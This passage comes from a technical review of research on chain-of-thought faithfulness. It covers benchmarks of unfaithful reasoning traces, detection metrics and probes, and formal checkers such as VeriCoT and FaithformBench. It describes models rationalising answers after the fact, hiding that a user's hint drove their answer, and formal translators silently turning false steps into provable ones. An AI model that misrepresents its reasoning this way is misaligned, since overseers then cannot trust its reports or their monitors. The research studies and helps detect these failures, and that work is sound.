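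Two experts labelled each trace separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure. In a third round they checked each other's labels and discarded any trace they still disagreed on. They attributed about 42% of the unfaithful traces to post-hoc reasoning and 58% to "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps look coherent but lack a real connection to the question or the answer. Of the eight more specific signs they also recorded, the most common were skipped steps (24%) and selective explanation (20%), in which the model argues at length for its choice and barely considers the other options.

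All eight signs are features of the text, which limits what the labels can establish about faithfulness. If a model jumps to a conclusion and the trace shows the jump, the trace is an accurate record of poor reasoning. A trace can also be unfaithful without showing any of the signs. The triangle trace, which doesn't mention the user's remark, has no gaps or contradictions, so an annotator who saw only the question and the reasoning would probably call it faithful.

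One of the benchmark's examples shows how uncertain a label can be. A model is asked what "coma" originally stood for. It writes that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, and correctly concludes that it didn't stand for anything. The annotators marked this as unfaithful because the model overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion follows from the etymology, since a word borrowed from Greek isn't an acronym. The trace may still be unfaithful, but the text gives little reason to think so.

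The annotators' reported agreement is high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the domain, but it was measured after they had discussed their differences and discarded the unresolved cases. It therefore doesn't show how often two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The paper acknowledges that the labels rest on observable signals and leaves checking them against the model's internals to future work.

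The benchmark's evaluation covered eleven detection methods, including two simple baselines. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the detector flags. A language model that judged the whole trace had the highest F1 in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Adding mistakes to the reasoning, a perturbation test, worked fairly well for Llama on AQuA (F1 of 0.67), where each step of the algebra depends on the one before, but perturbation tests usually scored below 0.5 on TruthfulQA.

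F1 can overstate how good a detector is when most of the traces are unfaithful, because a detector that flags nearly everything will then be right most of the time. Answer tracing, which follows the probability of the answer through the reasoning, had an F1 of 0.76 on Llama's HLE-Bio traces. Its kappa with the human labels, a stricter measure, was only 0.05, about what random guessing would achieve. The whole-trace judge had much higher kappas, between 0.30 and 0.67 on LogiQA and AQuA.

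The judge has an advantage, though, because the benchmark's evaluation prompt describes the same two patterns, post-hoc rationalisation and spurious reasoning, as the annotators' instruction sheet. Agreement with the annotators shows that a language model can read a text the way they do. Testing whether either of them has detected a mismatch between the text and the computation behind it requires a different kind of label.

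### Labels from edited models and constructed tasks

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit the model instead of the text. For example, they change the capital of France to Berlin in one copy of a model and to London in another. When asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies should answer No, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

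A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. If $\bar{M}$ is an edited model, $\bar{\varepsilon}_i$ the explanation that matches its edit and $\tilde{\varepsilon}_i$ the one that matches the other model's, the metric's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly:

$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar{\varepsilon}_i,\,\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\in Z} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathcal{F}_{\bar{M}}(\bar{\varepsilon}_i) > \mathcal{F}_{\bar{M}}(\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\right]$$

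Here $Z$ is the set of pairs. A metric that assigned scores at random would get 0.5. The experiments covered four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects of a given category and answering questions that need several facts. The table gives the results for chain-of-thought metrics on three of these tasks, with the Qwen-2.5-7B result first and the Gemma-2-9B result second.

| Metric | Fact checking | Object counting | Multi-hop questions |
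|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

No metric beat 0.5 significantly in every setting, and none did on the multi-hop questions for either model. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, with a significant result in five of the eight combinations of task and model, but it still ranked about 40% of pairs incorrectly. The filler-token test ranked 82% of the fact-checking pairs correctly for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma, so its result on one model was a poor guide to its result on the other. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting off an explanation can leave broken sentences that are unlike the model's usual input. A fall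 in the answer's probability may then be partly due to the unusual input.

The highest scores also depend on how the researchers edit the model. In the main experiments, the edit is a false statement in the prompt. When they changed Qwen's weights with MEMIT instead, the fact-checking score for filler tokens fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and the score for early answering fell from 0.75 to 0.48. Zaman and Srivastava report that the two editing methods agree closely on this task, with a correlation of 0.91 across all the metrics. But two of the metrics score close to zero under both methods, which would make the correlation high even if the others changed order.

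Simulatability and counterfactual edits look worse than they are because they return only a few possible values. They often give both explanations the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. When the researchers turned early answering into a yes-or-no test, its score on fact checking dropped from 0.75 to 0.03 for the same reason. This supports using probabilities when comparing explanations, but it doesn't show that the yes-or-no tests give higher scores to unfaithful explanations.

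Labels from edited models are reliable only if the edits worked. The researchers checked this by measuring whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to the edited model than the unfaithful one. It was in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capitals. A low score on analogies could therefore be due to a poor metric or a failed edit. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations from templates or with GPT-4o, because explanations from the edited models often failed to mention the edit. The test therefore measures whether a metric can detect a sentence that contradicts a planted fact, which is easier than judging reasoning that the model wrote itself. None of the metrics was a prompted judge.

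Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva's *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (2026) presents BonaFide, a benchmark of tasks whose output reveals the intermediate computation that the model must have carried out. A trace that describes a different computation can therefore be labelled unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, cite the paper's finding that perturbation metrics had below-chance AUROCs on these labels. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random unfaithful trace a higher score than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance and a lower value means that the detector tends to score faithful traces higher. The labels don't depend on an annotator's impression of the text, but only a narrow range of tasks can provide them, because an ordinary question about medicine or law has many possible routes to the same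 answer.

### The accuracy confound

Detectors can also do well or badly for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. The best-documented reason is the model's accuracy. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) showed this in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, where they repeated part of Lanham and colleagues' work using three families of open models. They used the quick measure of how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, in which a high rate counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

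Bentham and colleagues first found that some weak models scored as very unfaithful simply because they favored a particular letter and chose it whether or not they reasoned first. They therefore divided each model's score by the rate at which it picked the same letter again after the options were shuffled. With this correction, the weak models no longer looked unfaithful, but the scores now rose and fell with accuracy. The share of the variation that accuracy explained ($R^2$) went from 0.025 to 0.74.

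An accurate model scores badly on this measure because removing its reasoning can change few answers, as with Lanham and colleagues' larger model on the easy ARC questions. But some of the correlation comes from the correction. A model that knows the answer chooses a different letter when the options move, which makes the divisor smaller and the corrected score higher. So 0.74 probably overstates how closely the original measure tracks accuracy. Bentham and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

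That study compared whole models. Angdembay and colleagues looked for the same confound in individual traces, using the human labels from *FaithCoT-Bench*. The public release has 1,303 traces with a full label:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 | 45% |
| Right answer | 682 | 107 | 14% |

Of the 340 unfaithful traces, 233 (68.5%) have wrong answers, as do 281 (29.2%) of the 963 faithful ones. A detector that flagged every trace with a wrong answer would have only two possible outputs, so its AUROC would be $(1 + 0.685 - 0.292)/2 = 0.697$. Angdembay and colleagues report 0.696 for the 633 traces on which they could compare all their metrics. This detector isn't usable, since it needs the answer key, but a real one ought to beat it.

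None of the metrics beat the answer key. The best was the step-removal score, which reached 0.651, and only when the researchers reversed it. The others included a program that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones (0.569) and the number of steps in the trace (0.575). Only a prompted judge beat the answer key. GPT-4o-mini, which saw the question, the options and the response but not the correct answer, reached 0.782 on the full set of labels, compared with 0.703 for knowing whether the answer was wrong.

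The 69% figure, and so the strength of the confound, depends on which version of the benchmark's labels one uses. The paper that introduced *FaithCoT-Bench* counted 1,183 traces, with 204 of the 389 unfaithful ones (52%) on wrong answers. With these counts, the detector that uses only whether the answer is wrong would have an AUROC of $(1 + 0.524 - 0.238)/2 = 0.643$. The number of unfaithful traces with right answers fell from 185 to 107 between the two versions, even though the second has more traces. Changes this large are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect agreement between the annotators.

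Each trace in the release also has a code from 1 to 4, and according to Angdembay and colleagues, the documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. They noticed this by comparing the models' stored answers with the answer key, which showed that 785 of the 789 traces with codes 3 and 4 had correct answers. Someone also reported the mismatch on the project's public issue tracker on 9 July 2026, and the maintainers corrected the documentation on 27 July. The mistake did not affect the faithful and unfaithful labels, but any earlier analysis that relied on the documentation to separate right answers from wrong ones would have swapped the two.

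The annotators may have contributed to the confound too. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the annotators could see whether each answer was correct, and people who know that an answer is wrong tend to judge the reasoning more harshly. If so, part of the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness comes from the annotators' bias.

### Right answers and wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues tested each signal separately on traces with wrong answers and traces with right answers, so that a detector couldn't benefit from predicting which answers were wrong. The task was to distinguish honest errors from unfaithful ones among the wrong answers, and genuine reasoning from rationalisation among the right ones.

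| Signal | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step-removal score, read backwards | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Shifts in the answer's probability between steps, read backwards | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Steps that don't follow from earlier ones | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Prompted judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.679 | 0.830 |

On wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect (the interval for the step-removal score runs from 0.462 to 0.598). On right answers, several metrics were somewhat informative, but not always in the intended way. Counting the steps that don't follow worked no better than counting all the steps, and using the proportion of such steps instead worked no better than chance. Correcting for length barely weakened the first two signals in the table.

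This result is a problem for anyone who wants to use a low-compute metric to choose which traces to examine closely. The metrics fail on wrong answers, and most of the unfaithful traces in the current release have wrong answers. The judge does better but also gets worse on wrong answers, and its scores vary widely by subject. On AQuA it scored 0.88 on wrong answers and 0.91 on right ones, but on TruthfulQA it scored only 0.60 and 0.72. A reader can check algebra from the trace alone, which often isn't possible for a confident false statement about the world. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers tried only one prompt, so a stronger judge might narrow the gap.

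Angdembay and colleagues repeated the analysis with the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness and found the same pattern. They take this as evidence that the pattern doesn't come from the way the four codes combine correctness and faithfulness. But the same two annotators assigned both the codes and the yes-or-no labels, so any bias against wrong answers would affect both.

### Why the step-removal score points the wrong way

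A high step-removal score is supposed to mean that the answer depends on the written reasoning, but among the 633 traces, unfaithful ones usually scored higher than faithful ones. With higher scores taken to indicate faithfulness, the AUROC was 0.349 overall and 0.333 for traces with right answers.

This happens because the metric rates the traces that deserve the most trust as the least faithful. Traces that were faithful and correct averaged 0.23, compared with 0.37 for honest errors, 0.40 for unfaithful errors and 0.41 for rationalised right answers.

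Angdembay and colleagues think the score measures how much the answer depends on the text. A model that can solve the triangle problem doesn't need every line of its derivation. If a researcher deletes the line that gives the third side, the model works it out again and still answers 30 cm, so the score is low. If the model couldn't have found 30 cm by itself, only the written steps support the answer, and deleting one affects the answer more. The score is then high, even though the model wrote the derivation to fit an answer it already had.

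To test this, they built a second set of traces with a hint. They took mathematics problems that a model had got wrong, added a remark such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure" that pointed to the correct option, and kept the traces in which the model switched to that option without mentioning the remark. They compared these with traces from problems the model had solved unaided. The step-removal score again tended to rank the hinted traces as more faithful, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. Annotators' taste and the accuracy of the final answers can't explain this result, because no annotator was involved and all the answers were correct.

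The researchers concede that it is less independent than it seems. They chose the genuine traces from problems the model could already solve, where deleting a step should matter least. The difficulty of the question could therefore produce the same result without any rationalisation.

The explanation also fits the hinted traces better than the benchmark's. The usual argument for perturbation tests is that a predetermined answer stays the same when the reasoning is changed. This should hold as long as whatever determined the answer is still present. A researcher can remove the hint from a hinted trace, leaving only the text to support the answer. But if the model itself was biased towards B, deleting a sentence wouldn't remove that bias, and the answer should be stable. The benchmark's result may therefore arise simply because easy questions produce both stable answers and tidy reasoning that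 annotators like. In either case, a low step-removal score is poor evidence that a trace is unfaithful, and developers shouldn't use it in place of labels when they evaluate other detectors.

### Do probes find the same thing as the annotators?

A model's activations might reveal whether a wrong answer was an honest error even when the text doesn't. Angdembay and colleagues fed each finished trace back into the model and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token. They could do this only for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, because the other two models are closed.

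On wrong answers, the probe separated faithful from unfaithful traces in Llama with an AUROC of about 0.67 on traces it hadn't seen. In Qwen it got 0.55, which could be chance. On right answers, the probe reached 0.70 in Qwen. Llama's result was not statistically significant, and its probe had only 26 unfaithful traces to learn from. In both models, a probe trained on wrong answers didn't work on right ones, and vice versa.

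The researchers suggest that an unfaithful error and a rationalised right answer may be different phenomena with different internal signatures. The evidence is thin because it rests on one significant result per model. The probes also use activations from the model processing a completed trace, which can differ from the activations that produced it. But the probes do show that the text and the activations hold somewhat different information. On Llama's 144 wrong answers, the judge's scores were almost uncorrelated with the probe's. The judge alone had an AUROC of 0.60 and the probe alone 0.66, while averaging their scores gave 0.70.

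Expert labels are scarce, so researchers often create unfaithful traces to train detectors. The simplest way is to give a model the correct answer and tell it to write a convincing derivation. Angdembay and colleagues did this with seven open models, and for each one, a probe could tell these traces from genuine solutions better than chance. They then tested the Llama and Qwen probes on the traces that annotators had labelled and found no significant transfer. For Llama's wrong answers, the average over all layers was 0.43.

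Training on the hinted traces worked somewhat better. A probe trained on Llama's hinted traces had an average AUROC of 0.62 on the annotated wrong answers, which is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.017$). A probe given only the questions didn't transfer, so problem difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. Strangely, the hinted traces all end in correct answers, yet the probe transferred significantly only to wrong answers. For Qwen, probes trained on hinted traces from the mathematics problems didn't transfer. Hinted traces from LogiQA gave a weak positive result for Qwen but none for Llama.

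The hinted labels have their own weakness, because the hint may not be what led the model to the right answer. When the researchers asked Llama the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them, so for many of these traces it might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. When they kept only the 47 traces from problems that the model had failed repeatedly, the transfer was about as strong (0.60) but no longer statistically significant.

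Angdembay and colleagues advise checking any set of manufactured traces against annotated ones before training a detector on it. This is sensible, because a detector could score well on instructed rationalisations and be useless on traces that a model writes unprompted. But if a detector fails to transfer, that doesn't show which set is at fault. The model certainly had the answer before it wrote the reasoning in the instructed traces, whereas for the annotated ones, two readers concluded from the text that something was wrong.

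## How are chains of thought checked by formal methods?

Formal checking starts with autoformalisation, in which a language model translates the reasoning into a formal language. A solver or proof checker can then test it, and the result does not depend on how convincing the steps sound.

The usual formal language is first-order logic. It has names for objects (Charlie, Bob), which it describes with functions ("the birth year of") and predicates ("is a parent of"). It also has connectives such as *and*, *not* and *if … then*, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). For example, "every child has a parent" becomes $\forall x\,(\mathit{Child}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,\mathit{Parent}(y, x))$. A set of premises $\mathcal{F}$ *entails* a statement $F$, written $\mathcal{F} \models F$, if $F$ is true in every situation where all the premises are true.

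A constraint solver such as Z3 checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. It can therefore test whether a statement $F$ follows from a set of premises. If the premises and "not $F$" can't all be true together, $F$ must follow. In the triangle example, the premises are that the third side $c$ is positive and that $c^2 = 25 + 144$. Adding $c \neq 13$ leaves no solution, so $c = 13$ follows. If adding $F$ itself leaves no solution, $F$ contradicts the premises.

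A proof checker such as Lean needs a proof to check, usually written by a mathematician or a language model. A small trusted program then confirms that every step obeys the rules. This check is reliable, but the search for a proof can fail, and running out of time doesn't show whether the statement is true or false.

In standard logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, because no situation makes all the premises true and the statement false. If a translation error makes the premises inconsistent, any later step can therefore pass the check.

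### Translating a finished chain

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, check chains of thought that a model has already finished. Their system, VeriCoT, keeps a store of accepted formulas, which is empty at the start. If $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$ is the store before step $i$, VeriCoT handles the step as follows:

1. *Formalise the step.* A language model translates the sentence into a formula $F_i$, reusing existing names where it can and declaring new ones where it must. If several attempts fail, the step is *untranslatable*.
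2. *Test for contradiction.* If $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \models \neg F_i$, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. *Test for entailment.* If $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \models F_i$, the step passes and joins the store.
4. *Look for supporting premises.* Otherwise, a language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, drops any that contradict the store and combines the rest into $P_i$. If $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \cup \{P_i\} \models F_i$, the step passes. If not, it is *ungrounded*.

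The whole chain passes only if every step does.

In a shortened, three-step version of the paper's example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. According to the text, he was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document contains the rule that children qualify if they are under 21 and live with a parent.

| Step | Formula | Premise that VeriCoT has to add |
|---|---|---|
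| "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob" | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | The same statement, from the question |
| "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year (common sense) |
| "So Charlie qualifies" | Qualifies(charlie) | The rule about children under 21, from the document |

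None of the three steps follows from the store alone, although a human reader would accept all of them. Whether a chain passes therefore depends heavily on the search for premises. When Feng and colleagues switched it off, the share of chains that passed on one dataset fell from 45.2% to 3.3%.

The search for premises is also the least formal part of the method. The model could invent a premise that makes a bad step pass, so VeriCoT can have another language model judge whether each premise is acceptable. This judge accepted 87% to 96% of the premises that came from the text and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones, depending on the dataset. A passed check therefore depends on these judgements as well as on the solver.

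The example also shows how easily people misread formulas. Feng and colleagues write that if the chain had contained "at most 15" instead of "at most 18", VeriCoT would have found a contradiction with the common-sense premise. But that premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with an age of at most 15. By the rules above, the step would be ungrounded unless the model also supplied a lower limit.

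Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three datasets, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model. ProofWriter consists of short, artificial sets of facts and rules. SARA, part of a larger legal benchmark, has questions about tax statutes, and BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts. The table's column for failing chains is calculated from the published figures in the other columns.

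| Dataset | Chains that pass | Right answers among passing chains | Right answers among failing chains | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

Passing VeriCoT's check strongly predicts a right answer on ProofWriter, where the share of right answers differs by about 33 percentage points between passing and failing chains. On BioASQ the difference is only about 4 points, so Feng and colleagues' conclusion that passing is a strong predictor doesn't hold there. Their measure, *precision*, is the share of right answers among passing chains, so it can't show how many of those chains contain a faulty step that VeriCoT missed.

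VeriCoT passed more chains than the methods Feng and colleagues compared it with. One of them, a simpler pipeline that translates each step directly, passed at most 10% of chains on any dataset, but its precision was slightly higher than VeriCoT's on ProofWriter and SARA.

Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. When the researchers sent the errors back to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning, more chains passed the checker, but accuracy changed little. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, the pass rate rose by 8 to 10 points and accuracy by about 1 point.

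### Constraining the chain while the model writes it

Most ungrounded and untranslatable steps arise because people, and the models trained on their writing, leave things out. A different approach is to have the model write in a form that a program can check. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) bases such a system on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which links proofs to computer programs. A type is a label, such as "whole number" or "amount in dollars", that limits what a program may do with a value. Under the correspondence, each statement is a type, and a proof of "if P, then Q" is a program that turns evidence for P into evidence for Q. Perrier proposes accepting a chain of thought only if it can be read as a program whose types fit together.

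The system prompts GPT-5 to write its solution using a few operations, such as extracting a number, adding, multiplying and stating the conclusion. It then builds a graph that connects the starting numbers to the operations and their results. Three criteria determine whether a solution with $N$ steps passes:

- *Coverage* is the share of steps that pass the type check and fit into the graph.
- The *evidence validity rate* (EVR) is the share of steps whose preconditions hold, for example that an addition has two numbers as inputs.
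- *Path existence* (PE) is 1 if a chain of typed steps leads from the starting numbers to the conclusion, and 0 otherwise.

The general rule is

$$\text{certify} \iff \text{coverage} \geq \alpha \;\text{ and }\; \text{EVR} \geq \beta \;\text{ and }\; \text{PE} = 1$$

with $\alpha = 0.50$ and $\beta = 0.60$.

For example, in one problem a bush has 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 single ones. GPT-5 writes 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187. Both steps fit into the graph, have inputs of the right type, and connect the starting numbers to the answer, so the solution passes. But the wrong solution 6 + 20 = 26 and 26 + 67 = 93 would pass too, because its types and sums are correct and the criteria don't test whether adding 6 to 20 makes sense in this problem.

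A stricter version also checks units. In one of Perrier's examples, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the task is to find the total. GPT-5 correctly calculates 500 − 60 = 440 and 500 + 440 = 940, but labels the 60 as a count instead of a dollar amount. The strict version rejects the solution for subtracting a count from dollars. Perrier presents this as catching invalid reasoning that happens to give the right number, but it looks more like a labelling error, since the problem states the 60 in dollars and subtracting it is correct.

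Perrier tested the system on 199 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GPT-5 wrote three solutions to each question, and the system discarded those that failed and chose an answer by a vote among the rest. If none remained, it gave no answer. The relaxed version, which required only a path and an EVR of at least 0.30 instead of the general rule's 0.60, got 69.8% right. The strict version got 54.3% and the baseline got 19.6%.

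The baseline model gave answers without written reasoning, so the 50-point gain combines the benefit of the type checks with the benefit of writing out steps, which ordinary chain-of-thought prompting also provides. A fairer baseline would have been a vote over three ordinary chains of thought. The baseline's score is also very low for GPT-5 on grade-school problems. Perrier mentions that outputs were often cut off during development, so the baseline might have lost some answers that way.

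To isolate the effect of filtering, Perrier let all the structured solutions vote, including those that had failed. Accuracy was then 35.7%, which would mean that filtering added 34 points. But this figure is inconsistent with the paper's other results. With three solutions per question, if the vote was right for only 35.7% of questions, at most 57% of individual solutions could have been right, yet the paper reports 63.5% (762 of 1,200). The total of 1,200 is also inconsistent with three solutions to each of 199 questions, which make only 597. Filtering probably helped, since accepted solutions were right 87% of the time and rejected ones 41%, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

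The system also constrains the writing less than its description suggests. Most of the selection happens after GPT-5 has finished, and accuracy fell to 48.9% when Perrier enforced a rigid grammar during writing. The system certifies the structured program, which can differ from the model's prose. In 19% of the certified solutions, fewer than half of the operations matched the natural-language chain of thought. Perrier concedes that the traces do not necessarily drive the model.

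### Letting a solver compute the answer

In the designs described so far, the language model produces the answer and a program checks the reasoning. In Faithful CoT, mentioned earlier, the model instead writes a program, and an interpreter runs it to compute the answer. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues introduced this system in 2023 in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

For the raspberries, the model might write the Python line `total = 6 * 20 + 67`, and the interpreter returns 187. If the model writes `6 + 20 + 67` instead, the interpreter returns 93. In both cases the step from program to answer is faithful by construction: the program shows exactly how the answer was computed, and a reader can change a number and see the answer change.

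The guarantee doesn't cover the translation, because the program doesn't record why the model wrote `6 * 20` instead of `6 + 20`. The model may have understood the problem, copied a pattern from similar problems, or worked out 187 internally and then written a calculation that produces it.

Later systems extended the design to harder logic problems, where the translation often goes wrong in one of two ways. Some programs don't run, usually because of a syntax error, and the error message helps the model repair them. Others run but encode the wrong meaning, so there is no error message to guide a repair.

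*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect programs that run but misstate the problem. The language model first drafts several plans in ordinary language, each listing the problem's objects, variables and constraints. It then writes a program for each plan, and a solver determines which of the multiple-choice options satisfy the program. The system discards the program if no option or more than one option satisfies it, because an exam question should have exactly one right answer. The final answer is chosen by a vote among the remaining programs.

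On AR-LSAT, a set of analytical puzzles from the American law-school admission test, this improved considerably on two earlier systems, Logic-LM and CLOVER. The table shows accuracy both when the solver must produce every answer and when the system falls back on an ordinary chain of thought for questions where the translation fails.

| System | Language model | Solver only | With fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
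| Logic-LM | GPT-4 | 19.6% | 43.0% |
| CLOVER | GPT-4o | 46.8% | 62.8% |
| Draft-and-Prune | GPT-4 | 78.4% | 80.7% |
| Draft-and-Prune | GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.8% |

With the fallback enabled, more than half of Logic-LM's right answers came from ordinary chains of thought that no solver had checked, so the guarantee did not cover them. A system like this should tell users whether a solver checked their answer.

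Discarding programs also works less well outside exams, because it relies on knowing in advance that exactly one option is right, and many real questions have several acceptable answers or none. It also fails to remove a mistranslated program that happens to select a single wrong option, and that option can win the vote if the model makes the same mistake under most of its plans.

### A proof certifies the formula, not the sentence

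Autoformalisation is the weak point of all three designs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove the translated steps follow from the translated premises, but can't guarantee that the original sentences are correct. How much this matters depends on how often the translation changes the meaning and whether translation errors tend to hide mistakes in the reasoning.

Most tests of translators use only correct statements, so they omit the errors that a reasoning checker is supposed to catch. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests translators on both correct and incorrect steps. A well-formed translation can still fail in three ways. In *error induction*, a valid step becomes a false formal statement. In *silent correction*, an invalid step becomes a true one. In *semantic drift*, the statement keeps the right truth value but means something else.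 For example, a translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would preserve every truth value but lose all the content.

The researchers began with 1,179 chains of thought that human experts had marked as error-free, for math problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. GPT-5.2 split them into 12,784 steps, paired each step with the earlier steps it depends on, and wrote a second version of each step with a subtle error. A panel of three language models judged that 97.8% of these changes made the step false, and people who checked 219 items mostly agreed.

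Eight translators then turned both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove each statement and its negation. If the prover refutes the translation of a valid step, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of an invalid step, the translator has corrected one. The summary score over $N$ pairs of steps is

$$\text{UFLB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FNR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FPR} + \text{AFFR}$$

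FNR is the share of valid steps with a refuted translation, FPR is the share of altered steps with a proved translation, and AFFR is the share of all $2N$ inputs for which the translator produced nothing usable. The score is a lower bound on how often a translator is unfaithful, because it misses semantic drift and any case the prover can't settle.

Four of the translators, Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, were small models trained for this task. All four silently corrected many errors. Goedel was the best at translating valid steps and had the lowest overall score of the four, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues think the silent corrections are a side effect of training these models to produce provable statements.

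The counting method may exaggerate this trade-off, because the rates are calculated over all steps, including those for which the translator produced nothing usable. A translator that often fails, like Herald, therefore has fewer chances to correct an error. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. The other four translators, all large general-purpose models, silently corrected fewer errors than the specialised ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had better overall scores than Goedel on every dataset. Their prompt may have helped, since it included an instruction not to correct mistakes and two examples of false statements translated unchanged.

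General-purpose models still made errors of this kind, and the examples show how varied they are:

| Altered step (false) | Translator | What the translation did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun | Replaced 118 with the correct value, 108 |
| The length of the line segment is 12 units (it is 13) | GPT-5.2 | Dropped the geometry and stated that 12 = 12 |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 | Made the false equation a premise, then concluded it from itself |
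| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus | Treated n as a whole number, so that Lean rounds both fractions down to 0 |
| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is 45) | Kimina | Treated x as a whole number, so that the premise can't be true and anything follows |

In the Kimina example, when the step gave the correct value of 45, the same translator treated x as a real number, as the problem intends. In each row, Lean's proof is correct, and someone who saw only the verdict would conclude that the step was valid.

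Error induction was less common. In one case, Herald left out the condition that three numbers are the roots of a given equation. Without it, a true claim about the sum of their cubes became false, and the prover found a counterexample. A checker that made this mistake would reject a correct step, which wastes a reader's time but doesn't hide an error.

These results come from mathematics in Lean, so they don't give an error rate for VeriCoT, which uses a different formal language and applies it to law and medicine. But VeriCoT also uses a language model to find premises that make a step pass, which gives the model another way to repair a bad step without reporting it. A developer could test any such checker as Cornish and colleagues did, by planting known errors in the steps and counting how many still pass.

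### Accepting a partial proof

A single bad formula can spoil the result when a program has to translate a whole problem before checking anything. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) reduces this risk by translating each step separately. A language model receives premises and a hypothesis, then writes a list of derivations, each with the premises or earlier derivations that support it. It also labels the hypothesis true, false or uncertain. For each derivation, the system translates only the claim and its stated supports, and the theorem prover Prover9 tries to prove the claim from those supports. The system leaves out derivations that fail this check, but doesn't treat failure as evidence that a step is wrong.

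If the model's verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the hypothesis, and then its negation, from the original premises and the validated derivations. The system changes the verdict if either attempt succeeds. It never overrules a verdict of true or false.

Canoğlu and Qara ran this on four logic benchmarks with five language models. The prover validated 93% of the derivations on the three benchmarks that allow "uncertain" as an answer. How many of them it validated for a given question also predicted, to some extent, whether the model's original verdict was right:

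| Benchmark | Verdicts right, some derivations validated | Verdicts right, all derivations validated |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (problems written by experts) | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| ProofWriter | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| ProverQA (6 to 9 reasoning steps) | 57.1% | 65.3% |

This signal is useful in practice because it doesn't require an answer key. But the figures combine results from all five models, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose derivations failed most often, also had some of the weakest original verdicts. Differences between models may therefore explain part of the effect, and a developer who uses only one model might see a smaller one.

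The ProverQA row shows a more basic limit, which is that checking steps one by one can't reveal a missing step. Even when every derivation was valid, the verdict was right only about two-thirds of the time. Canoğlu and Qara found that the models often wrote a series of good steps, stopped about halfway to the conclusion and answered "uncertain".

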